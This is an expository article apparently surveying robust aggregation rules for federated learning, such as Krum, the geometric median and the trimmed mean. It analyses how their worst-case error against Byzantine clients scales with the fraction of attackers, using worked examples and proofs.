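# How the errors of Krum, the geometric median and other robust aggregation rules depend on the number of malicious clients

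## Malicious clients and the rules that replace averaging

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each phone, hospital or company works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which normally averages the changes it receives. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and proposed it for data too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check whether a participant computed its change correctly. A participant with broken software, or one under an attacker's control, can send anything. Robust aggregation rules are formulas that replace the plain average so that a few such participants cannot wreck the model. Theorists compare these rules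 by their worst-case error and by how that error grows with the number of malicious participants.

### One round, and one bad client

Each participant is called a client here, though many papers say "worker". *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses the version in which each round begins with the server broadcasting the model's current parameters θ, a long list of numbers. Each honest client computes the gradient of its own loss at θ, which is the vector pointing in the direction that raises the model's error on that client's data fastest, and sends it back. The server uses an aggregation rule F to combine all the vectors it receives into a single vector R. The server then takes a small step against R, replacing θ by θ − γR, where γ is the learning rate. McMahan and colleagues had the server average locally trained models instead of gradients, but the server still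 has to turn many vectors into one.

A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem of 1982, in which commanders must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The theory assumes that Byzantine clients know the rule, see the honest vectors before choosing their own, and can collude. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, concede that attackers rarely know this much in practice, but defend the assumption because a method that withstands omniscient clients also withstands every other kind. Those other kinds include clients with no ill intent. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes of failure, along with outright attack.

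Here, n is the number of clients and f is the largest number of Byzantine clients that the rule is set to withstand. The server does not know which clients are Byzantine, and some rules need f as an input. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that the server can estimate f from past failures. The target is the honest mean, the average of the n − f honest vectors.

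A single malicious client (f = 1) can make the plain average take any value. Suppose n = 17 and the sixteen honest vectors add up to s. If the seventeenth client wants the average to be some vector u, it sends 17u − s, and the average is exactly u. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the same for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients in advance doesn't help. Chen and colleagues point out that averaging a random subset doesn't help either in their setting, where the attacker can know the server's random draws.

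### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat an obvious replacement for averaging, which is to output the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose thirteen honest clients send the numbers −6, −5, …, 6 and three of four Byzantine clients send 1000. The fourth sends 187.5, which is then the average of all seventeen numbers. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the rule picks 187.5. The rule would not pick 1000 itself, but the three clients that send it move the average to the fourth client's number.

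One could instead search every subset of n − f vectors for the most tightly packed. That is robust, but the number of subsets explodes: 2,380 for n = 17 and f = 4, about 10²³ for n = 100 and f = 25. Krum, which the same authors proposed in March 2017, is a compromise between the two ideas. It scores each vector by its distances to its near neighbours only, and ignores the rest:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=x_{i^*}\ \text{ with } s(i^*)\le s(i)\text{ for all } i.$$

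Here $N_i$ is the set of the n − f − 2 vectors closest to $x_i$, excluding $x_i$, and ties go to the client with the smallest identifier. The running time grows as n² times the length of the vectors, plus a small term for sorting.

The proof for n − f − 2 neighbours assumes n > 2f + 2. Up to f of a vector's neighbours may be Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the proof requires that number to be positive. With n = 17, the condition allows f to be as high as 7, and at f = 4 a vector has 11 neighbours, at least 7 of them honest. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition was necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) instead counts n − f − 1 neighbours, for which f < n/2 is enough. Allouah and colleagues describe the same neighbourhood as the n − f nearest vectors including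 $x_i$ itself, which adds zero to the sum. With n = 17, f can now be as high as 8, and at f = 4 the neighbourhood contains 13 vectors.

The two versions differ by one neighbour, which is easy to miss. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) also count n − f vectors, including the vector itself, and say that their rule is the same as the original. But the original counts n − f − 2 other vectors, not n − f − 1, so the two versions can pick different vectors, as they do in the worked example further on. Software has mostly kept the older count. For example, Flower, a widely used federated-learning package, sums over the n − f − 2 closest vectors (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). A bound proved for the later version therefore does not automatically apply to the program a practitioner is running.

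Krum throws away all but one of the vectors it receives. Multi-Krum keeps more of them, averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores:

$$\text{Multi-Krum}_m(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac1m\sum_{i\in M}x_i,\qquad M=\text{the } m \text{ lowest scorers}.$$

The March 2017 report defined Multi-Krum as a procedure in which the server runs Krum, removes the winner, and repeats until it has m vectors. The report also mentioned a faster alternative, taking the m lowest scorers at once, but had not proved it resilient. The name now usually refers to this alternative. At m = 1 the rule is Krum and at m = n it is the plain average, as Gillespie (2026) notes in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* before settling on m = n − f − 2. Bareilles and colleagues focus on m = n − f and cite several empirical papers in which practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

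### Medians and the trimmed mean

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\in\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^n\|y-x_i\|.$$

Squaring the distances in this formula would make the minimiser the average, so the robustness comes entirely from leaving them unsquared. A vector twice as far away pulls twice as hard on the average, whereas every vector pulls on the geometric median with unit force at any distance. Four Byzantine clients among seventeen can therefore pull with a total force of at most four, which the thirteen honest clients balance at a point not too far from their own centre.

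Statisticians had used the geometric median for decades before Chen and colleagues applied it to this problem in May 2017, naming Google's federated learning as the application. Their server divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages. With one client per batch, this is the formula above. The minimiser generally has no closed form, so implementations approximate it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (2022) uses a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, an iterative method that needs only a few calls to an averaging routine. The paper credits this version to *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* by Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019).

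The two remaining rules treat each coordinate of the vectors as a separate list of n numbers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle number of each list. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest and averages what remains. If $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted values in one coordinate, its output there is

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(j)},$$

an average of 9 numbers when n = 17 and f = 4. Allouah and colleagues credit both rules to Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, which appeared in March 2018. Medians were in the air by then. A month earlier Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, had put forward a group of median-based rules, three of them by the count of the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022).

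On a line, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both equal the ordinary median. In two dimensions they can differ. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), because zero is the middle value in both coordinates, while the geometric median is roughly (0.21, 0.21).

### Seventeen numbers on a line

The thirteen honest clients again send −6, −5, …, 6. Their mean is 0, so a rule's output is also its error. The honest variance, which is the average squared distance of the honest numbers from their mean, is 14. The four Byzantine clients try two attacks. In the first they all send 1000, and in the second they all send 6, copying the largest honest number.

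| Rule | Four clients send 1000 | Four clients send 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 235.3 | 1.41 |
| Krum, 2017 count (11 neighbours) | tie between −1, 0 and 1 | 4 |
| Krum, later count (13 with itself) | 0 | 3 |
| Multi-Krum, later count, m = 13 | 0 | 3.23 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 2 | 2 |

The crude attack ruins the average but barely affects Krum, because no honest number has a 1000 among its nearest neighbours. Under the later count, the number 0 wins with a score of 182. Under the 2017 count, −1, 0 and 1 all score 146, and Krum breaks the tie by identifier.

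Copying the 6 works much better against Krum, because the honest numbers near the resulting five 6s gain close neighbours. Under the later count, 3 and 4 have the same neighbourhood, which consists of −2 to 5 and the five 6s. Their scores are 105 and 112, so Krum outputs 3. The 2017 count drops the farthest neighbour, −2, which lowers the scores to 80 for 3 and 76 for 4, so Krum outputs 4. Multi-Krum with m = 13 discards the four lowest honest numbers and keeps all four of the attackers' numbers.

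The median is the ninth of the seventeen numbers in order, which is 2 under either attack. The trimmed mean drops −6 to −3 at one end and the four attackers' numbers at the other, then averages the rest, −2 to 6. It also gives 2, but only because these numbers are evenly spaced.

The Byzantine clients could do even more damage against Krum. If they send 8, the later version outputs 4, but if they send 9, its output returns to 0. The most damaging value is a moderate distance from the honest numbers, and that distance depends on how widely the honest numbers are spread.

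In the right-hand column, the plain average comes closest. Robust rules can do worse than averaging against a mild attack because they discard or discount honest information, but they limit the damage an attack can do. A fair comparison therefore has to use the worst case over all inputs, relative to the honest variance. The robustness coefficient κ measures this.

### Orders of error and the two limits

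Papers usually report such worst cases as orders, which leave out constant factors. An error that is O(f/n) is at most some fixed multiple of f/n. An error that is Ω(f/n) has a worst case of at least some fixed positive multiple of f/n. Θ(f/n) means both, so the worst-case error is proportional to f/n up to a constant factor. Θ(1), or "order one", means that the error stays between two positive constants. An O bound may be larger than the true worst case, so comparing the O bounds of two rules does not show which rule is better.

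The expression f/(n − 2f) appears throughout this theory, and how far it exceeds f/n depends heavily on the range of f/n. While f/n is at most one quarter, f/(n − 2f) is between one and two times f/n, so it has order f/n. At n = 17 and f = 4, it is 4/9, or 0.44, compared with 0.24 for f/n. At f = 8 and the same n, it is 8, which is seventeen times f/n.

We therefore need to consider two limits separately. In one, the fraction f/n of malicious clients goes to zero, and we ask whether a rule's worst-case error also goes to zero. It does if the error is of order f/n, but if the error is of order one, it stays above zero however many honest clients are added.

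No aggregation rule can guarantee a bounded error when half the clients are malicious, so the concern is how fast the guarantee deteriorates as f/n approaches one half. Suppose that n = 16 and f = 8, and that eight clients send 0 and eight send 1000. The honest clients agree perfectly, but the server cannot tell which group is honest. Whatever it outputs is at least 500 away from one of the two groups, and replacing 1000 with a larger number can make this distance arbitrarily large.

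How rules rank when few clients are malicious is a poor guide to how they rank when nearly half are, and the reverse is also true. Allouah and colleagues list some bounds that, constants aside, have the form 1 + f/(n − 2f), and others that have the form of its square. Both forms tend to 1 as f/n goes to zero, so the bounds have the same order in that limit. At n = 17 and f = 4 the two expressions are still close, at 1.44 and 2.09, but at f = 8 they are 9 and 81.

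### Distance and squared distance

Farhadkhani and colleagues bound the distance between a rule's output and the honest mean, while Allouah and colleagues, Bareilles and colleagues, and Tupitsa and colleagues bound the square of that distance.

The error rates in Yin and colleagues are also unsquared. They contain a term proportional to α, the paper's symbol for the Byzantine fraction, so the squared rates contain a term proportional to α². (The paper uses n for the number of data samples on each machine, not the number of machines.) Chen and colleagues give an error that grows with the square root of the number of faulty machines, so its square grows in proportion to that number. But this error is in the final model's parameters, not in a single aggregated vector, so squaring alone does not make it comparable with κ.

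When the honest variance is 1, a distance of at most √(f/n) is the same guarantee as a squared distance of at most f/n. With four Byzantine clients out of seventeen, the first bound is 0.49 and the second is 0.24, so anyone who compares them without converting will think one rule is twice as accurate as the other.

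## Measuring a rule's error against the spread of honest updates

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of n vectors and every set S containing n − f of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the average of the vectors in S. When S is the set of honest clients, $\bar x_S$ is the honest mean, the left side is the rule's squared error, and the factor multiplying κ is the honest variance.

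In the example of seventeen numbers on a line, the honest variance was 14. When four clients copied the 6, the later version of Krum output 3, giving a squared error of 9 and a ratio of 9/14, or 0.64. The median's ratio was 0.29 and the plain average's was 0.14. But κ must bound this ratio for every input. If the four clients send 8, Krum outputs 4 and its ratio rises to 16/14, so Krum's κ is at least 1.14 at n = 17 and f = 4. The plain average has no finite κ, because a single client can move it anywhere.

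### Every subset, divided by its variance

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) explains that the bound has to hold for every S because the server does not know which clients are Byzantine. A rule that always averages clients 1 to 13 and ignores the other four has zero error if those thirteen are honest, but its error is unbounded if client 1 is Byzantine. If the definition fixed S in advance, this rule could get a perfect score. Instead, the rule's single output has to satisfy the inequality for each of the 2,380 possible honest groups.

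Because S ranges over all subsets, the definition also covers the powerful attacker assumed in the theory, without any model of how attackers behave. The f vectors outside S can be anything, including vectors chosen with full knowledge of the rest. The definition also assumes nothing about the honest vectors, which need not be random samples or cluster around a true value.

Dividing by the variance makes the measure independent of scale. If all seventeen numbers are multiplied by 100, the median moves from 2 to 200. Its squared error grows from 4 to 40,000, but the honest variance grows from 14 to 140,000, so the ratio is still 0.29. A fixed limit on the error alone could not hold for all inputs, since an attacker's vectors can lie further away without standing out when the honest vectors are widely scattered. If the vectors in S are all identical, the variance is zero and the rule has to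 output exactly that vector. The lower bound below relies mainly on this requirement.

Both sides of the inequality are sums over coordinates. Allouah and colleagues use this to show that, for a rule that treats each coordinate separately, a κ proved for single numbers also holds for vectors of any dimension. But the honest variance usually grows with the dimension, so the error can grow even if κ stays the same.

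### The smallest coefficient, κ*

A rule that is (4, 9)-robust is also (4, 100)-robust, so the definition does not attach one number to each rule. Bareilles and colleagues fix this by taking the worst ratio over all inputs:

$$\kappa^*(F)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S}\;\frac{E_S}{V_S}.$$

Here $E_S$ is the squared distance from the rule's output to $\bar x_S$, and $V_S$ is the variance of the vectors in S. The supremum is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. If the vectors in S are all equal and the rule outputs their common value, the ratio is 0/0, and the paper sets it to −∞ so that it does not affect the supremum. If they are all equal but the rule outputs something else, the ratio is infinite and the rule is not robust.

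Every κ proved for a rule is therefore an upper bound on κ*, and any single input gives a lower bound, as the four 8s did for Krum. The two bounds can be far apart, which matters when comparing rules. At n = 17 and f = 4, Allouah and colleagues proved coefficients of 8.67 for Krum and 8.35 for the geometric median. A sharper proof by Bareilles and colleagues lowers Krum's coefficient to 8.42, still slightly above the geometric median's. At n = 25 and f = 6, the same proof lowers Krum's coefficient from 8.77 to 8.52, which puts it below the geometric median's 8.54. This reversal comes from a better proof rather than a change in either rule, so it doesn't show which one is more robust.

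Showing that one rule has a smaller κ* than another requires an upper bound for the first that is below a lower bound for the second. Published bounds sometimes meet this condition. With seventeen clients and f = 1, the trimmed mean's κ* is at most 0.43 and Krum's is at least 1. With f = 2, the trimmed mean's κ* is at most 1.07 and Krum's is at least 1.14, so the trimmed mean's is still smaller. From f = 3 on, the trimmed mean's upper bound (2.08 at f = 3) is above Krum's lower bound (1.33 at f = 3), so these bounds don't show which rule has the smaller κ*.

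Bareilles and colleagues also object that Allouah and colleagues called their coefficients tight when they are loose. The disagreement is about constants. Allouah and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that its coefficients have the right order when f/n stays a fixed distance below one half. The sharper proof for Krum reduces a factor of 6 to about 5.83, which leaves the order unchanged. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact κ* of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as open problems.

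### No rule gets below f/(n − 2f)

Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every robust rule. The proof uses one input, in which n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1.

First let S be the n − f clients that sent 0. Their updates have zero variance, so the inequality forces the rule to output 0.

Now suppose instead that the clients that sent 1 are honest, and that f of those that sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest group then consists of f ones and n − 2f zeros, and its mean is f/(n − f). The rule sees the same n numbers as before, so it still outputs 0, and its squared error is

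$$\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2 .$$

A list of zeros and ones with mean p has variance p(1 − p). With p = f/(n − f), the honest variance is

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{n-2f}{n-f}=\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}.$$

The squared error divided by the variance is f/(n − 2f), so κ must be at least that large. For example, with n = 17 and f = 4, the second honest group has nine zeros and four ones. Its mean is 4/13, the squared error is 16/169, and the variance is 36/169, so the ratio is 4/9.

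A server could reduce its error in the second case by outputting something between 0 and 4/13. But it would then be wrong in the first case, where the honest clients agree perfectly, so its ratio there would be infinite. The floor exists because a rule that always follows a unanimous group of n − f clients gives no influence to an honest minority with unusual data.

| f/n | Floor on κ | Floor divided by f/n | Smallest worst-case error, in honest standard deviations |
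|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0102 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 4/17 | 0.444 | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 10 | 2.12 |

The last column gives the square root of the floor, which converts it from a squared distance to a distance. The floor depends only on the fraction f/n, so adding clients does not lower it if the share of attackers stays the same.

As f/n goes to zero, the floor shrinks to zero in proportion. A rule's worst-case error could therefore also go to zero, but the floor doesn't prove that such a rule exists. The trimmed mean is one, but Krum and the two medians are not. As f/n approaches one half, the floor grows without limit, roughly doubling each time the remaining distance to one half is halved. For example, it rises from 4.5 at f/n = 0.45 to 9.5 at f/n = 0.475.

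All this assumes that the server has set f to the true number of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that if a rule is set for f attackers but only b are present, the guarantee for f still holds, but the floor becomes f/(n − b − f). The proof is the same, with f ones in a larger honest group. Setting f = 8 among seventeen clients when only four attack raises the floor from 0.44 to 1.6, and even with no attackers it is 0.89. Withstanding more attackers than are present also raises the floor for rules that take no f as an input. The median of seventeen numbers withstands eight attackers whatever the server expects, so its coefficient against four is at least 1.6.

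Setting f too low can be much worse. In the line example, a trimmed mean set for three attackers drops only three of the four 1000s and outputs 92.3 instead of 2. Larger values from the attackers would move the output further, without limit. Chen, Zhang and Huang use the trimmed mean to prove that a rule with a guarantee against f attackers can have none against f + 1. They do not claim that every rule fails this way, and the median is one that doesn't.

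### From aggregation error to training error

So far κ describes a single round. To carry it over to training, suppose that each honest client sends the exact gradient of its loss over all its data. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss of client i, H for the set of honest clients and $\ell_H$ for their average loss. Allouah and colleagues assume that there is a constant G such that, at every model θ,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)-\nabla \ell_H(\theta)\|^2\le G^2 .$$

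The left side is the honest variance in a round that starts from θ. G² therefore bounds how much differences in data can make the honest clients' gradients differ, so a rule with coefficient κ has a squared error of at most κG² in any round.

They also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. With a learning rate of 1/L, the change in the honest loss over round t satisfies

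$$\ell_H(\theta_t)-\ell_H(\theta_{t-1})\le\frac{1}{2L}\Big(\|R_t-\nabla \ell_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2-\|\nabla \ell_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2\Big),$$

where $R_t$ is the rule's output. The loss is certain to fall as long as the honest gradient is longer than the aggregation error. Near a minimum the gradient shrinks, and eventually the Byzantine clients can cancel what remains of it. Adding up T rounds, the intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

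$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla \ell_H(\theta_t)\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\frac{2L\,(\ell_H(\theta_0)-\ell^*)}{T},$$

with ℓ* the lowest value the honest loss can approach. The last term goes to zero as training continues, but κG² does not. The guarantee concerns the gradient and not the loss itself because the loss of a neural network may have many valleys, and gradient descent can only promise to come close to a flat point.

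The server still has to choose one of the T models, and it cannot see the honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues have it choose the model at which the aggregate $R_t$ was shortest. Their theorem states that the squared honest gradient there is at most

$$4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(\ell_H(\theta_0)-\ell^*)}{T}.$$

The last line of the proof mistakenly sets the honest gradient at the chosen model equal in length to $R_t$, although the two can differ by up to √κ·G. With that difference included, the same steps give 9κG² in the limit of many rounds. A follow-up by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, avoids the problem by bounding the average over all rounds, as in the formula above, where the constant is 1. The bound is of order κG² in each case.

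No algorithm can do fundamentally better. Allouah and colleagues adapt an argument by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), which is the zeros-and-ones input again with loss functions in place of numbers. Take n = 17, f = 4 and G = 1, and let the model be a single number θ. Thirteen clients have the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and four have (θ − 13/6)²/2, which is lowest at 13/6. If the thirteen are the honest ones, the best model is 0. If the four are honest along with nine of the thirteen, the best model is 2/3. The clients' messages are the same in both cases, so the server has to choose one θ for both. Whatever it picks is at least 1/3 away from one of the two best models, and here that distance is also the length of the honest gradient. Its square is 1/9. For general n, f and G, the same construction gives

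$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2\;\ge\;\frac14\cdot\frac fn\,G^2 .$$

Gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule cannot reach the compromise at 1/3. Thirteen clients send identical gradients in every round, so the rule outputs their shared gradient and the model goes to 0. In the second case, the squared gradient at 0 is 4/9, which equals G² times the lower bound on κ and is four times the general lower bound.

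A rule with κ of order f/n therefore gives training the best order of error that any method can guarantee. If κ is of order one, the error bound stays at order G² even when only one of a thousand clients is malicious.

These differences disappear when G = 0. All honest clients then send the same gradient, so the honest variance is zero and every rule with a finite κ outputs that gradient exactly. Training proceeds as if there were no attackers, and the squared gradient goes to zero at a rate of 1/T whether κ is 0.5 or 500. If clients each draw a thousand examples from the same population, G is small but not zero, because their gradients still differ slightly.

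Chen, Zhang and Huang extend the analysis to clients that take several local gradient steps before reporting, which is closer to how federated learning works in practice. Their upper and lower bounds on the training error are both proportional to f/(n − b − f), so setting f higher than necessary also makes the final model less accurate.

### When no single G² exists

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues show that the assumption of one G for all models fails even for least-squares regression. Their example has two honest clients, no attackers, and a model that predicts θ times the input. One client has a single data point with input 1 and target 0, and the other has one with input 0 and target 1. The clients' gradients are θ and 0, with variance θ²/4. This variance grows without limit as θ does, so no G² can bound it for all models.

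They replace the assumption with one already common in federated optimisation, which lets the spread grow with the honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)-\nabla \ell_H(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla \ell_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

In the two-client example the average gradient is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

The effect on training follows from the one-round inequality. If g is the length of the honest gradient, the squared aggregation error is now at most κG² + κB²g². The loss is certain to fall only while g² exceeds this, that is, while

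$$g^2>\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

and only if κB² is less than 1. Otherwise the error can grow as fast as the gradient that should correct it. The squared gradient, averaged over all rounds, ends at or below the right-hand side.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove a matching limit for all algorithms. No guarantee is possible once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), and below that the squared gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below

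$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

When B = 0, this is the earlier result, and the breakdown point is one half. The breakdown point falls to one third when B = 1, so a server with seventeen clients can withstand five attackers but not six. At f = 4, the lower bound is 0.11G² when B = 0 and 0.2G² when B = 1.

Constant factors matter more here than in the rest of the theory because the guarantee requires κB² < 1. At n = 17 and f = 4, a rule that reached the floor of κ = 4/9 would have a guarantee for any B² below 2.25, while Krum's proved coefficient of 8.42 gives a guarantee only for B² below 0.12. With few enough attackers, a rule with κ of order f/n can tolerate any given B, but a rule whose κ stays of order one has a limit on B however few attackers there are.

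Experiments in the same paper suggest that early breakdown happens in practice. Ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One to nine Byzantine clients joined them and reversed the sign of their own gradients. The server averaged each vector with its nearest neighbours, then applied Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. With all four rules, training failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. A breakdown at one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. The experiment shows that robust training can fail when well under half the clients are Byzantine, but it used one attack on one task, so it does not confirm the formula.

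Two papers from 2026 build on this assumption. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses the same breakdown point and gives another bound on B², based on the similarity of the clients' Hessians (the matrices that describe how their losses curve).

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, consider clients that compute gradients on random samples of their data, as most do in practice. Earlier lower bounds under this assumption depended on f/n, so they could not show whether a rule with a large κ leads to a large training error. Ruan and colleagues prove that gradient descent with (f, κ)-robust rules cannot, in general, avoid an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²). A particular rule may still do better than its published κ suggests, since that κ may be well above κ*. They also find a second unavoidable error, of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), where σ² bounds the variance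 from random sampling. This second error remains even when G = 0, unless clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients.

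## Krum's error and why it stays of order one

Krum's worst-case error does not go to zero as attackers become rarer. With one Byzantine client among 1,001, the lower bound on κ for any rule is 0.001, but Krum's κ* is at least 1. A single client can therefore move Krum's output one standard deviation of the honest clients' vectors away from their mean. Krum is still robust, since its κ* is finite for every f below n/2. Allouah and colleagues proved both results in 2023, and Bareilles and colleagues improved both bounds in 2026. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) had proved Krum's robustness only for n > 4f, and the original guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues used a different criterion.

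### An upper bound in three steps

The idea of the proof is that the vector Krum picks has a low score, so it is close to its neighbours. Many of those neighbours are honest, and honest vectors are, on average, close to the honest mean. The output therefore cannot be very far from the honest mean.

The proof uses the later version of Krum, in which the neighbourhood $N_i$ holds the n − f vectors nearest to $x_i$, including $x_i$ itself. Dividing every score by n − f does not change the winner and turns the score into an average squared distance:

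$$\bar s(i)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

Let w be the winner and S the set of honest clients, with mean $\bar x_S$ and variance $V_S$.

Krum selects the client with the lowest score among all n clients, so that client's score is at most the average score of the honest clients.

**The average honest score is at most twice the honest variance.** An honest client's neighbourhood contains the n − f vectors closest to it. There are also n − f honest clients, so its average squared distance to them is at least as large as its score. Averaging over the honest clients gives

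$$\bar s(w)\;\le\;\frac{1}{(n-f)^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\;=\;2V_S .$$

The last equality follows from writing $x_i-x_j$ as the difference between two deviations from the honest mean and expanding the square. The cross terms cancel because the deviations sum to zero, leaving one variance for $i$ and one for $j$.

**The winner has at least n − 2f honest neighbours.** The winner's neighbourhood and S each contain n − f of the n clients, so they must overlap. Two groups of 13 among 17 clients share at least 9. For each client i in the overlap, going from the output to the honest mean by way of $x_i$ gives

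$$\|x_w-\bar x_S\|^2\le 2\|x_w-x_i\|^2+2\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

Now add this up over the overlap. The left side becomes at least n − 2f times the squared error $E_S$. On the right, the squared distances from the output to these clients add up to at most $(n-f)\,\bar s(w)$, which is at most $2(n-f)V_S$. Their squared distances from the honest mean add up to at most $(n-f)V_S$. Therefore

$$(n-2f)\,E_S\le 4(n-f)V_S+2(n-f)V_S,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa^*(\text{Krum})\le\frac{6(n-f)}{n-2f}.$$

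At n = 17 and f = 4, the bound is 8.67. It depends on the number of attackers only through the fraction (n − f)/(n − 2f), which compares the size of the neighbourhood with the number of honest clients certain to be in it. This fraction approaches 1 when attackers are rare, so the bound approaches 6. At f = 8, with n still 17, only one honest client is certain to be in the neighbourhood, and the bound is 54.

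Chen, Zhang and Huang extend the bound to the case where the server sets f too high. If only b clients are Byzantine, the winner's neighbourhood contains at least n − b − f honest clients, and the bound becomes 6(n − b)/(n − b − f). With four Byzantine clients among seventeen, setting f = 8 instead of 4 raises the bound from 8.67 to 15.6.

The same formula yields a bound for the older count, which Flower still uses. The older count is n − f − 2 other vectors, the number the later version would use if the server set it for f + 1 attackers. The bound is 6(n − f)/(n − 2f − 1), or 9.75 at n = 17 and f = 4. It requires n > 2f + 2, as does the 2017 proof.

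### From 6 to 5.83

The inequality with the two factors of 2 is a special case of Young's inequality, which holds for any positive weight λ:

$$\|a+b\|^2\le(1+\lambda)\|a\|^2+\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)\|b\|^2 .$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the version above. But the two terms have different limits in the proof, $2V_S$ for the first and $V_S$ for the second, so it pays to put a smaller factor on the first. Bareilles and colleagues keep λ open until the end, where the constant in front of (n − f)/(n − 2f) is

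$$2(1+\lambda)+1+\frac1\lambda=3+2\lambda+\frac1\lambda .$$

This is smallest at λ = 1/√2, where it equals 3 + 2√2 = (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. (The theorem that collects the paper's upper bounds prints ≥ where it means ≤, but the proofs have the right sign.)

The new constant is easier to interpret than the old one. In root-mean-square terms, the output is at most √2 honest standard deviations from its neighbours, and the honest vectors are one standard deviation from their mean. These distances add up to at most √2 + 1 standard deviations, and squaring √2 + 1 gives the constant.

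No choice of λ could change the order of the bound, because the constant never falls below 5.83.

### Nine zeros and eight ones

Proving that the error stays large requires an input on which Krum does badly even when f/n is small, since an upper bound that stays near 6 doesn't rule out a small error.

Suppose nine of seventeen clients send 0 and eight send 1, with f = 4. The neighbourhood of a 0 contains all nine 0s and four 1s, so its total score is 4. The neighbourhood of a 1 contains all eight 1s and five 0s, so its total score is 5. Krum outputs 0.

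Now suppose that the four Byzantine clients are all among the nine that sent 0. Of the 13 honest clients, eight sent 1 and five sent 0, so their mean is 8/13, or about 0.62. Krum still outputs 0, because the Byzantine clients make the zeros outnumber the ones by nine to eight. The squared error is 64/169 and the honest variance is 40/169, so the ratio of error to variance is 1.6.

The ratio has a simple form here. If a share p of the honest clients sent 1 and Krum outputs 0, the squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio is p/(1 − p). This is the number of honest clients in the losing cluster divided by the number in the winning one, or 8/5 in the example. The attackers do most damage when they join the smaller honest cluster and that cluster is just large enough to win with their help. For an even number of clients the winning cluster needs a lead of two, so Bareilles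 and colleagues obtain two formulas:

$$\kappa^*(\text{Krum})\;\ge\;\begin{cases}\dfrac{n-1}{n-2f+1} & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{n-2}{n-2f+2} & \text{if } n \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

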